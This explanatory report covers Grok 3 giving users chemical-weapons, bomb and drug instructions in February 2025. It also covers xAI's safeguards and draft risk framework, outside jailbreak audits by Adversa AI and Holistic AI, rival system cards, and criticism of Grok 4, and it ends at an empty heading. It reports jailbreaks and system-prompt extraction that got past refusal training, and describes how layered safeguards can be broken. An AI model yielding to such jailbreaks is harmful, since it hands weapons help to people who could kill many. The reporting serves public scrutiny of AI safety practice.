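# Grok 3 and chemical-weapons instructions, February 2025

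## What xAI had built and promised by February 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that is now part of SpaceX. People use it on its own website and apps and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI released Grok 3, the third generation, on 17 February 2025, first to paying subscribers and from 20 February also to free users. Within a week, users were showing detailed guidance on chemical weapons that the chatbot had given them, most prominently in a thread on X by the technology influencer Linus Ekenstam. By then xAI had made several relevant promises, and whether it had broken them depends on what they said.

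From the start, xAI promoted Grok for the questions it would answer. The launch post, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), advertised "a rebellious streak" and a readiness to take "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". *Meet Grok* (Pringle, 2023) contrasted it with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which listed political bias, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content" among the subjects it would not discuss. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are. At the Grok 3 launch, Musk used the phrase "maximally truth-seeking AI" and said that the truth is sometimes at odds with political correctness, as Daily Sabah reported. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) described a product with fewer guardrails than some competitors and an "Unhinged Mode" for deliberately offensive answers.

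All of this concerns politics, taste and manners, and a company can allow rude jokes while still refusing to help with nerve agents. xAI said from the beginning that it meant to do something similar. Its 2023 post ended with a promise to work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". The usage policy that took effect on 2 January (xAI, 2025) forbade customers to develop chemical weapons with the service or to circumvent its safeguards, and those who did could lose their accounts. The ban on weapons development remains in the current policy, which the company publishes under its newer name, SpaceXSI. Such a policy gives the company grounds to close a user's account, but does not by itself prevent the model from answering.

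Grok 3 was also a much stronger model than its predecessors. Musk said it was trained with ten times the computing power of Grok-2, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judged its reasoning roughly equal to that of OpenAI's best models, as Nolan reported. According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), the company also presented DeepSearch, which it described as a new kind of search engine. DeepSearch scans the web and X and writes up what it finds.

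### How a company keeps a chatbot from helping with weapons

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text, including chemistry. Developers can try to remove the dangerous parts before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, describes this as effective against some unwanted capabilities. But it is expensive and error-prone on such large datasets, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why. In practice, much of the dangerous knowledge stays in, so developers rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

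The earliest safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people rate its answers and reinforces the ones they prefer, until the model declines such requests by default. This works well on plain requests but much less well on jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The training covers a finite set of examples, and a sufficiently strange wording can fall outside them. Developers collect jailbreaks and train against those too, but attackers then find new ones. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, left open whether such training can be made reliably robust.

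The figures give this doubt some support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other outsiders. It also reports that attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Those figures cover many kinds of attacks, not weapons requests in particular, and the success rate was falling.

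The system prompt is the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. It can list forbidden subjects. Later in 2025, xAI's prompt included an instruction to "politely refuse and explain why" when a request fell under a restriction, according to The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*. An instruction like this can make the model refuse requests that its refusal training missed, provided that someone has thought to list the subject. But the model processes the instruction as text, together with whatever the user types, so a jailbreak that overcomes the training may well overcome the instructions too.

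A filter, or classifier, is a program separate from the model that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks dangerous ones. Because it is separate, wording that tricks the chatbot won't necessarily get past the filter, and a filter on answers can catch dangerous content even when the question looked innocent. Filters can still fail, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers broke through several layers of safeguards by building an attack for each layer in turn. A filter also has to block dangerous requests without blocking chemists, doctors and emergency planners who have good reasons to ask about the same subject.

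Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It does not block harmful output itself, but it helps developers find what the other safeguards let through and fix it before release. Testers find only what they think to try in the time they have, and a few dozen of them cannot match the ingenuity of a few million users. A competent red team should still catch the easy failures, in which the model answers a dangerous question that is asked directly or with a well-known trick.

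Every layer of safeguards misses some harmful requests, so developers use several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How fast they can fix a flaw depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and the developer cannot then recall it or force a fix on the copies. xAI had released Grok-1 as an open-weight model in March 2024. Grok 3 ran only on servers that xAI controlled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a correction to all users at once.

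The company can correct the system prompt fastest, because it only has to edit a text file. It can deploy a filter within hours if it already has one to switch on or adjust, but building a good one from scratch takes longer. Refusal training is slower because it changes the model itself, and the developer then has to check that the new version still answers what it should.

xAI gave an accidental demonstration of the speed in the same month. Users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which the company leaves open to inspection, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation and that the company "immediately reverted it" once people pointed it out. Nolan reported the affair as a question of bias, which it was. It also shows how little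 stood between one employee and the instructions that governed every conversation. A company that can add a safeguard in an afternoon can lose one as quickly.

### Two earlier warnings

Outsiders had found Grok easy to misuse before Grok 3 existed. In the spring of 2024, Adversa AI, an Israeli security firm, tested how well leading chatbots resisted jailbreaks and ranked Grok joint last. *Study reveals Grok chatbot will detail illicit acts* (2024) reports the firm's finding that Grok needed little manipulation to give bomb-making instructions. A single firm ran the test on an early model, so the result is not direct evidence about Grok 3. But it warned xAI, ten months before Grok 3's release, that Grok's refusals were weak compared with those of its competitors.

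The second warning came in January 2025. According to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, some X users pointed out that Grok would explain how to make homemade explosives and add shopping links for the materials. The article mentions this in a single sentence, without names or exact dates, so it is weak evidence on its own. If the account is right, the problem was already public a month before the launch, in posts on the social network that Musk owns.

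### The promise made in Seoul

xAI's most formal undertaking dates from 21 May 2024, when it joined fifteen other companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), carried a comment from xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, to the effect that the major companies now agreed on basic safety standards. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the commitments in the same release and added that regulation would have to accompany them, since they were voluntary.

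In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them, taking into account how well its safeguards worked. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models came to them. If it could not keep a risk below the threshold, it would not deploy the model. The signatories also affirmed that they would red-team their models for severe threats, with internal and external testers. By the next summit, in France, each would publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them.

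That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records. xAI published its framework, marked "draft", on the first day.

### The draft framework of February 2025

xAI called the document a Risk Management Framework. It runs to eight pages and divides the dangers of AI into malicious use and loss of control, the second meaning systems that deceive or resist the people in charge of them. On malicious use the company began with a plain admission. Without safeguards, it wrote, advanced models could lower the barrier to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a group usually shortened to CBRN.

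Under the draft, Grok "would apply heightened safeguards" to any request carrying a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, or the use, development or proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. The draft gives step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence as an example. A request for detailed help in making a chemical weapon would clearly call for these safeguards. Among these risks, xAI would focus on what it called "catastrophic malicious use events", which it defined as more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

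The draft is less clear about what the heightened safeguards would be. It lists refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that produces a hazardous answer, as examples of what the company "may potentially utilize". xAI wrote more firmly that it would test its safeguards with internal and external red teams, and that it intended to design adequate safeguards into Grok "prior to releasing it for general availability". It also wrote that in an emergency it might cut off the accounts involved, or temporarily shut a system down entirely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

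A second version is dated 20 February, the day free users got Grok 3. It is still labelled the first draft, and the text is nearly identical apart from a corrected section number and one important change. The first version allowed Grok to answer requests covered by the trigger only when they came from vetted, highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors. In the second, xAI also allowed Grok to answer anyone whose request covers information "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

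A respectable argument for the exception is that a dangerous answer matters for its uplift, or how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, and refusing to repeat an encyclopedia entry protects nobody. Musk had defended Grok on similar grounds when he shared a screenshot of it answering a question about making cocaine and noted that its answers were limited to what was already public on the web. But a chatbot can also collect scattered facts, put them in order, explain the step a novice does not follow and answer the next question, all of which may be uplift even if every fact can be found by searching. The exception is wider still for a product sold with DeepSearch, because whatever the tool finds on the open web is, in one sense, available by an internet search. The draft does not say who decides what counts as "readily and easily available", or how.

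The framework did not cover Grok 3, which made the exception less important. It applied to "future AI systems not currently in development", and xAI used "Grok" in the rest of the document as shorthand for those systems only. On 10 February, Grok 3 was a week from release. The promise of adequate safeguards before general availability therefore applied only to models not yet in development, though a casual reader would take it to be about the chatbot called Grok. xAI also wrote "We train Grok to robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. The present tense does not fit the definition, because it reads like a description of the existing product. That sentence is the closest the document comes to a claim about Grok 3.

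Chemical weapons have a further problem, which would have remained even for a model that the draft did cover. xAI proposed to judge its safeguards by benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and to treat them as adequate only if the model's scores stayed within stated thresholds. These are the benchmarks for malicious use:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Reference score given in the draft |
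|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | repairing biology protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | finding mistakes in biology protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | computer-security exercises | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
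| WMDP-Cyber | hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

The thresholds are placeholders. Each entry reads "X%", with an example figure shown here in brackets, and xAI said it would choose the benchmarks and set the real numbers in a later version. The examples are fairly strict, since existing models already scored above the suggested ceiling in four of the six rows. A capable new model could stay below those ceilings only if its safeguards withheld answers or its training had removed the knowledge. This is a reasonable enough way to measure safeguards, though a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will refuse a persistent user in conversation.

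Four of the table's rows are about biology, two are about computer security, and none is about chemistry. The draft notes that the WMDP question set includes chemical security, but the table leaves that part out, so the omission is hard to explain by a lack of material. Adequacy meant scoring within the thresholds, and the draft gave no threshold for chemical weapons, not even an example. xAI promised an updated version within three months but missed the 10 May deadline, Dataconomy reported.

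The Seoul commitments covered the signatories' frontier models generally, with no exemption for those already in development. Grok 3 was plainly a frontier model, since Karpathy could compare it with OpenAI's strongest. The older, broader promise therefore applied to Grok 3. xAI had committed to assess the model's severe risks before deployment, including how well its safeguards worked, and to hold it back if the safeguards could not keep those risks within bounds.

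## The reports of February 2025 and xAI's response

On Tuesday 18 February, a day after Grok 3 became public, Adversa AI published the first outside report of breaking the model's safeguards. The firm had previously ranked an earlier Grok joint last for resistance to jailbreaks. According to *Yikes* (2025), a news story from the next day, it tested a beta version of Grok 3 Reasoning, the variant that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Adversa used what it called linguistic, adversarial and programming methods to get the model to reveal its system prompt, give instructions for making a bomb and describe ways of disposing of a body.

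Tangermann reported in *Researchers Find Elon Musk's New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* that three of the four jailbreak techniques Adversa tried worked on Grok 3. All four worked on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and none worked on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief executive, concluded that Grok 3's safety was on a par with Chinese models and below the Western standard. The test was small, and Adversa sells red teaming, so it gains when companies worry about jailbreaks. Still, the OpenAI and Anthropic results show that workable defences existed. The press accounts do not list chemical weapons among the subjects, and the closest one they list is bomb-making.

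Polyakov was more troubled by the leak of the system prompt, because an attacker who can read a model's instructions can plan around them. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder, said a few days later that the company kept its prompts open on purpose. If so, the leak gave attackers little they could not have obtained anyway, which weakens this part of the finding. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this line only kept Grok from reciting its instructions by accident.

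xAI opened Grok 3 to free users on 20 February, two days after Adversa announced that the model would explain how to build a bomb.

### The weekend of 22 and 23 February

By Saturday 22 February, users were sharing screenshots in which Grok 3, asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, named Donald Trump or, in other cases, Musk. xAI acknowledged the fault and responded quickly. The Decoder reported that the company added a line to the system prompt to keep Grok from commenting on such cases, and said that a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause. Babuschkin called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan. The episode did not involve chemistry, but it shows that xAI made repairs that week by editing the prompt first and leaving the model itself for later.

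On Sunday the complaints turned to physical danger. The Daily Dot described a post by a user it called an AI expert. The post linked to a chat in which Grok explained how to make methamphetamine, cocaine and other drugs. According to the user, Grok then moved on to nerve gas and finally to a chemical weapon it had invented and named. The user wrote that they were going public because the Grok team would not listen to private messages.

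The same article includes several other reports without dating them. A researcher used a jailbreak she considered easy to obtain a guide to Molotov cocktails and a prototype for a home missile-defence system. Other users said that Grok had helped them with 3D-printed firearms. People can make Molotov cocktails without AI, and a home missile-defence system is presumably unrealistic, so the reports are better evidence that Grok's refusals were failing on many subjects at once than of what anyone could have built with its answers.

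### Linus Ekenstam's thread

The press picked up the story from a thread by Linus Ekenstam, a co-founder of Flocurve, which makes software for finding sales leads. VentureBeat noted that he describes himself as an "AI evangelist". He was therefore not a habitual opponent of the technology, but the description doesn't indicate any training in chemistry or weapons.

Ekenstam's warning and his later message that xAI had added safeguards both appeared by Monday 24 February, a week after the launch, and the warning probably went up over the weekend. VentureBeat covered both posts and wrote in the same article that a user who goes by the name Wyatt Walls had shared screenshots of Grok's instructions "yesterday". MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) dates those screenshots to Sunday 23 February, so VentureBeat's article dates from Monday.

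Ekenstam wrote that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons of mass destruction. He said he had a full list of suppliers and directions for getting the materials, and that the compound could kill millions of people. In a separate post, which The Daily Dot quoted, he said he had also asked for ways to assassinate Musk and received several plans.

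He also said in a video statement that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach the xAI team to get it to take some things down or "just turn it off" for a while. He is the only source for that number. The Sunday poster's complaint about unanswered messages is consistent with his account, though that user may have been one of the nine. If the account is right, about ten people wanted to report a dangerous fault privately but could not find anyone at xAI to take the report, so their remaining option was a public thread.

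It is unclear what part Grok's web-search tool, DeepSearch, played. Neither VentureBeat nor The Daily Dot mentions it. A live web search could have compiled the list of suppliers, in which case Grok was gathering current commercial information as well as repeating old chemistry. But a language model can also write a plausible list of companies from memory, and some of them may not sell the product or even exist. Readers cannot tell which happened from Ekenstam's description without knowing which features he had switched on.

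### What Ekenstam showed and what he asserted

Ekenstam published some evidence. Werner's *Elon’s Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…* describes a redacted screenshot in which Grok advised Ekenstam on making an unnamed "toxin" in a "bunker lab", with ingredients and numbered steps. Werner's piece is a jokey personal blog post and a weak source, but its wording matches VentureBeat's where both quote the same posts.

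The screenshot supports only the claim that Grok 3 answered a request it should have refused. The hundreds of pages, the complete supplier list, the shopping list for laboratory equipment and the millions of possible deaths are Ekenstam's assertions. He may well have had all of it on his screen, but the length of the output is little evidence of its quality, because the chatbot will keep writing for as long as a user keeps asking. The estimate of the death toll is also weak evidence, since it came either from Ekenstam, who was in the sales-software business, or from the chatbot itself.

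The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the coverage mentions a chemist or other specialist checking the output. Language models produce wrong chemistry in the same confident tone as correct chemistry, and a layperson cannot tell them apart. Instructions with one bad step might yield nothing or injure the person following them. The agent that Grok supposedly invented for the Sunday poster, for example, may not work as a weapon, since nobody has ever made it.

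Ekenstam blacked out the details with good reason, since an unredacted screenshot would have given the instructions to everyone who saw the thread. But the redaction also meant that readers could not judge what he had. A qualified person could have examined the full chats in private and published only a verdict, but there is no sign that anyone did. The reports therefore give good reason to think that xAI's safeguards failed, but almost no basis for estimating how much the instructions would have helped someone make a chemical weapon.

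The reports also don't establish how hard it was to get past the safeguards. The Daily Dot wrote that users had got the information "easily", and Adversa's results make that believable, but neither the Daily Dot nor VentureBeat says what Ekenstam typed. His prompts matter because a model that describes a chemical weapon when simply asked has a much worse fault than one that does so after an hour of repeated attempts.

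### What xAI changed

The public information about the fix also comes from Ekenstam. He had complained that he could not reach xAI, but in an update to the thread, reported by Werner, he called its team "very responsive" and said that the new guardrails made it "a lot harder to get the information out". VentureBeat also quoted him as saying that the initial triggers now seemed to be working, but that it was still possible to work around some of them.

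xAI, Musk and the company's staff appear to have made no public statement about the chemical-weapons reports. Nor did the company publish any account of what it had changed, when, or for which subjects. Outsiders can only reason from the timing. The speed of the fix points to the prompt or a filter rather than to retraining, and xAI had repaired the death-penalty answers with a line in the prompt only days earlier. Ekenstam's word "triggers" suggests something similar, a check that reacts to certain subjects or phrases at the start of a conversation. A safeguard of that kind would stop the obvious questions and miss some of the roundabout ones, which is what he described. This is an inference, and xAI may have done more than he could see.

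His test was also limited. He knew which requests had worked before, and he found that some no longer did. That is useful evidence about those requests, but it does not show whether the safeguards covered other chemical agents, or the explosives and firearms that other users had asked about. Werner wrote that Grok 3 had stopped sharing such instructions altogether, then reported in the next paragraph that users could still get round the guardrails. He did not say that he had tried to get round them himself.

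### The dispute that xAI did explain

The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump became public over the same weekend, and xAI responded to that controversy publicly. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump and Musk* (2025) reports that users discovered the instruction when they asked who was the biggest spreader of misinformation with the "Think" setting on. That setting displays the model's reasoning, which mentioned the instruction. Walls's screenshots then showed its wording.

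According to The Decoder's running log, Babuschkin had confirmed the change by the end of Sunday and said that xAI had reversed it. He added that the line was "obviously not in line with our values", that Musk was not involved, and that the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. MacRumors relayed the observation that Babuschkin had also come from OpenAI.

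In response to the explanation, Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really alter Grok's system prompt without review. Babuschkin had said that the employee asked nobody for confirmation, while The Decoder reported that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went out.

When The Decoder asked Grok the same question in April 2025, the chatbot no longer named Musk or Trump and said that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify. It gave the same answer when the question was rephrased. The Decoder interpreted the change as intentional.

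Even so, the public learned far more about the political line in the prompt than about the chemical-weapons instructions. Within about a day, xAI explained how the line got there, confirmed its wording and announced its removal, which anyone could check by reading the prompt. It gave no information about the chemical-weapons problem. Part of this difference has an innocent explanation, since a weakness in refusal training can't be traced to a single line and deleted, as a sentence in a prompt can. A company also has good reason not to disclose how its safeguards work, because the details help attackers.

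Neither reason accounts for complete silence. The death-penalty answers were also a fault in the model's output, not the result of an offending line, and Babuschkin still discussed them in public. xAI could have confirmed that Grok had given out weapons instructions, said when it acted, and stated whether it had looked for similar failures elsewhere, without helping anyone make a weapon.

### How long the danger lasted

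Because Grok 3 ran only on xAI's own servers, the correction reached every user at once. Paying subscribers had access to the fault for at most a week, and everyone else for about four days, before xAI narrowed it. The chance that someone with the will, skill and equipment to make a chemical weapon asked Grok for help in so short a time was probably small. None of the coverage mentions anyone trying.

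The developer of a closed model can patch it for all users, which is an advantage, though a patch cannot delete answers that users have already saved. Ekenstam's tests showed that the gap had narrowed but not closed. xAI could have taken Grok offline until it had something better, as he had asked, but there is no report that it did.

More worryingly, xAI learned of these faults from users. They found the death-penalty answers, the line about misinformation and the chemical-weapons instructions, and xAI fixed each one after people complained publicly. This method works when the person who finds a fault is public-spirited and has an audience. Somebody who wanted a nerve agent would have no reason to post about the instructions, and xAI might never have learned that Grok would provide them. xAI was also relying on strangers for something it had undertaken to do itself. In its draft framework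 of 20 February, xAI (2025) had promised measures against the use of Grok to develop weapons of mass destruction, though the promise covered only later models.

Some users on X were unconcerned because they thought such knowledge would spread anyway. Professional testers took more interest. Holistic AI published its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) on 25 February, the day after VentureBeat's report.

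### The OECD's entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers press reports about harm from AI. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* classifies the case as an "AI incident", the monitor's term for harm that has already happened, rather than a "hazard", where harm is only possible. The label carries less authority than the OECD's name suggests, because a machine wrote the explanations and a notice on the page warns readers not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members.

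Those explanations are weak. The main one covers only the censorship of criticism of Musk and Trump, although chemical weapons come first in the title. For the articles that do concern weapons, the software's explanation is that the harm is real because Grok actually produced the instructions. The entry lists death and injury among the types of harm but identifies nobody killed or injured by a chemical weapon. By the monitor's own distinction, "hazard" would be the better word for the chemical-weapons reports.

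The entry is more useful as a record of how the news spread. It lists eight articles from 28 February to 5 March. Four are French pieces about the chemical weapons, three are about the censorship, and one is about uploading medical records to Grok. The first French piece appeared four days after VentureBeat reported the fix. On 4 March, the headline on the French site Developpez.com did not name Ekenstam and was still in the present tense: Grok 3 supplies hundreds of pages of instructions, with the full list of suppliers.

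## How Grok 3 and Grok 4 were compared with rival models, February to August 2025

Ekenstam's thread did not show whether other companies' safeguards would have worked where Grok 3's failed. On 25 February 2025, Holistic AI, a London firm that audits AI models for businesses, published a comparison. Grok 3 resisted one of the 37 known jailbreaks the firm tried. In the same number of attempts, DeepSeek's R1 resisted 12 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted all 37. In March, Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* that Anthropic's newest model had also resisted all 37.

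The firm put 200 further prompts on sensitive subjects to every model except Grok 3. Its published totals combine the two sets, but subtracting the failed jailbreaks separates them again:

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, of 37 | Unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | not tested |

R1 did slightly better than o1 on the 200 ordinary prompts, and nearly all its unsafe answers were responses to jailbreaks. "Unsafe" was a broad label in this part of the test and, according to Lazzaro, covered biased hiring advice and risky investment tips given without a warning.

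Millions of people could already use Grok 3, but xAI had not yet opened an API, the programming interface that lets testers send a model hundreds of questions automatically. Holistic AI therefore left Grok 3 out of the wider test and tried only the 37 jailbreaks. It ran them only in "Think" mode, to match the reasoning models in its comparison.

The audit has other limits. The firm does not say whether any of the 37 attempts concerned chemical weapons, or whether it ran them before or after xAI added safeguards that weekend. It took some of the prompts from its own private collection, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. It also sells audits and recommended regular audits on its own platform as one remedy. Even if a model resisted all 37 attempts, its failure rate on attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 8%.

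Small tests like this one also differ on which model is weakest. Adversa AI had broken R1 with all four of its techniques and Grok 3 with three, which puts R1 last, but Holistic AI puts Grok 3 last by a wide margin. Lazzaro mentions a third audit, by Cisco and university researchers, in which R1 blocked nothing. The ranking of Grok 3 and R1 evidently depends on the prompts. But Adversa and Holistic AI both found a large gap between those two and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a gap of 36 attempts out of 37 is too large to be due to chance.

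The result is worse for xAI because the attacks were well known, and red teaming before release should catch failures of this kind. Either xAI had not tested Grok 3 against a similar set of attacks, or it had seen the results and released the model anyway.

### What the companies published

Grok 3 had no system card, the document published with a model that reports its safety tests and safeguards. These cards are the main way outsiders learn how developers test models for weapons risks. The closest equivalent for Grok 3 was xAI's launch post of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), which gave scores on about ten benchmarks, including 84.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and printed the full code of a small computer game that Grok had written.

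xAI discussed safety in one sentence, near the end. It wrote that, after releasing its risk framework the week before, it was "particularly interested in accelerating progress in scalable oversight and adversarial robustness during training". Scalable oversight means supervising models whose work people cannot easily check, and adversarial robustness means resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks. The sentence presents both as areas for future work and includes no test results. The framework did not apply to Grok 3.

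Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from the same weeks, is more than forty pages long. Under Anthropic's rules, a model needs stricter protections, called ASL-3, once it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a CBRN weapon. To see how close Claude was to that threshold, the company ran two controlled trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

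Outside participants averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift was about 2.1 times, below the 2.8 times that the company considered acceptable. Every plan contained errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic kept its existing level of protection but wrote that its next model might well need ASL-3.

Anthropic reported much less on chemistry. It wrote that it ran no specific evaluations of chemical risk, because it gave biology priority, and that it drew on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. It had some safeguards for chemical risks but did not describe them. The card includes a request for a nerve agent as an example of what Claude should refuse, but Anthropic made up the example and did not present it as a test result.

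Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its standard mode, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor and still seldom broke Anthropic's rules on harmful requests. Anthropic measured this on its own test questions, but the model also resisted all of Holistic AI's jailbreaks. This suggests that a developer can make a chatbot less restrictive, as xAI wanted, and still have it refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is a closer comparison for Grok 3 because deep research, much like xAI's DeepSearch, searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI recognised that such a tool might assemble more detailed guidance for violent acts than its models would otherwise give. It listed further refusal training, a blocklist, filters on the answers and monitoring for abuse as safeguards. xAI's launch post does not discuss this risk or any such safeguards for DeepSearch.

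OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk for CBRN weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Such help would have meant a high rating, and under its own rules OpenAI could not deploy a model that still rated high with safeguards in place. On long questions about biological threats, a research version without the safety training scored above 20% in every category. The released version refused to answer and scored zero on the practical steps.

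All six tests that OpenAI lists under "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation" are about biology. The company said it had also run the chemistry questions from WMDP, but it did not include the results. xAI's draft framework used only the biology and computer-security questions from that collection. As of February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had therefore published no figure for how much these chatbots could help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards at least showed where their testing stopped, while xAI had not made clear whether it had tested for weapons risks at all.

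OpenAI also reported that outside red teamers got past some of deep research's refusals. On a set of hard cases, which OpenAI had collected because another of its models had failed them, deep research answered safely only half the time and o1 62% of the time. So although o1's perfect score in the audit shows that it resisted familiar attacks, a determined expert could still have gotten it to answer unsafely.

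Rivals also had lapses in publishing safety reports. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that OpenAI's card for deep research came weeks after the tool itself. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and had published no card for it by 9 April, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and thin. All these companies had promised in Seoul to be open about how they assessed risks, except where openness would increase the danger or give away too much commercial information. A company could use that exception to withhold the details of a chemistry test, but would find it hard to justify publishing no report at all on the same grounds.

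### The missed deadline

xAI missed the May deadline for its updated framework, which could have filled part of the gap. xAI had repeated the three-month promise in the draft of 20 February, but even if that restarted the clock, the deadline was 20 May. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which the non-profit graded the leading companies, still called the framework a draft. The institute urged xAI to bring it up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and to publish the evaluations it had actually carried out.

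The next version, from xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, three months late by the more generous count. The delay matters because xAI released Grok 4 in July. The draft covered only models that were not yet in development in February, so whether it applied to Grok 4 depends on when xAI began work on that model.

### Grok 4 and its critics

Grok 4 also came out without a system card. An anonymous tester tried it on 10 and 11 July and reported in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) that it answered requests about chemical weapons with little resistance. By 15 July xAI had apparently added simple keyword filters, but the tester wrote that they stopped none of the methods in the report. This is one person's account, but it closely resembles the events of February, when users also found the fault and could still get round xAI's first fix.

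The criticism that drew the most attention came from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, he complained that xAI had published no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He wrote that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that even R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes requires a jailbreak. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reporting, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found.

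Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged in his post. But their main complaint does not depend on trusting them, because anyone could check whether a system card existed. For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether it had a system card or planned to release one, and got no reply.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied to the critics on X. He said it was false that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. He may well have been right, but that would not answer most of the criticism. A capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wants a weapon, and a company also has to test whether its safeguards prevent this. Marks asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model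 Card* (2025) about six weeks after the model's release.

By then the rivals had become more worried about their own models. Anthropic later adopted the ASL-3 protections, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. On 17 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) for a tool that combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser. According to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), the company treated the tool as "High capability" in biology and chemistry because it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February OpenAI had expected its models to reach that level soon, and it took less than five months. Grok 4 was xAI's most advanced model, so xAI had good reason to ask whether it might give a novice similar help.

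### Do missing safeguards amount to negligence?

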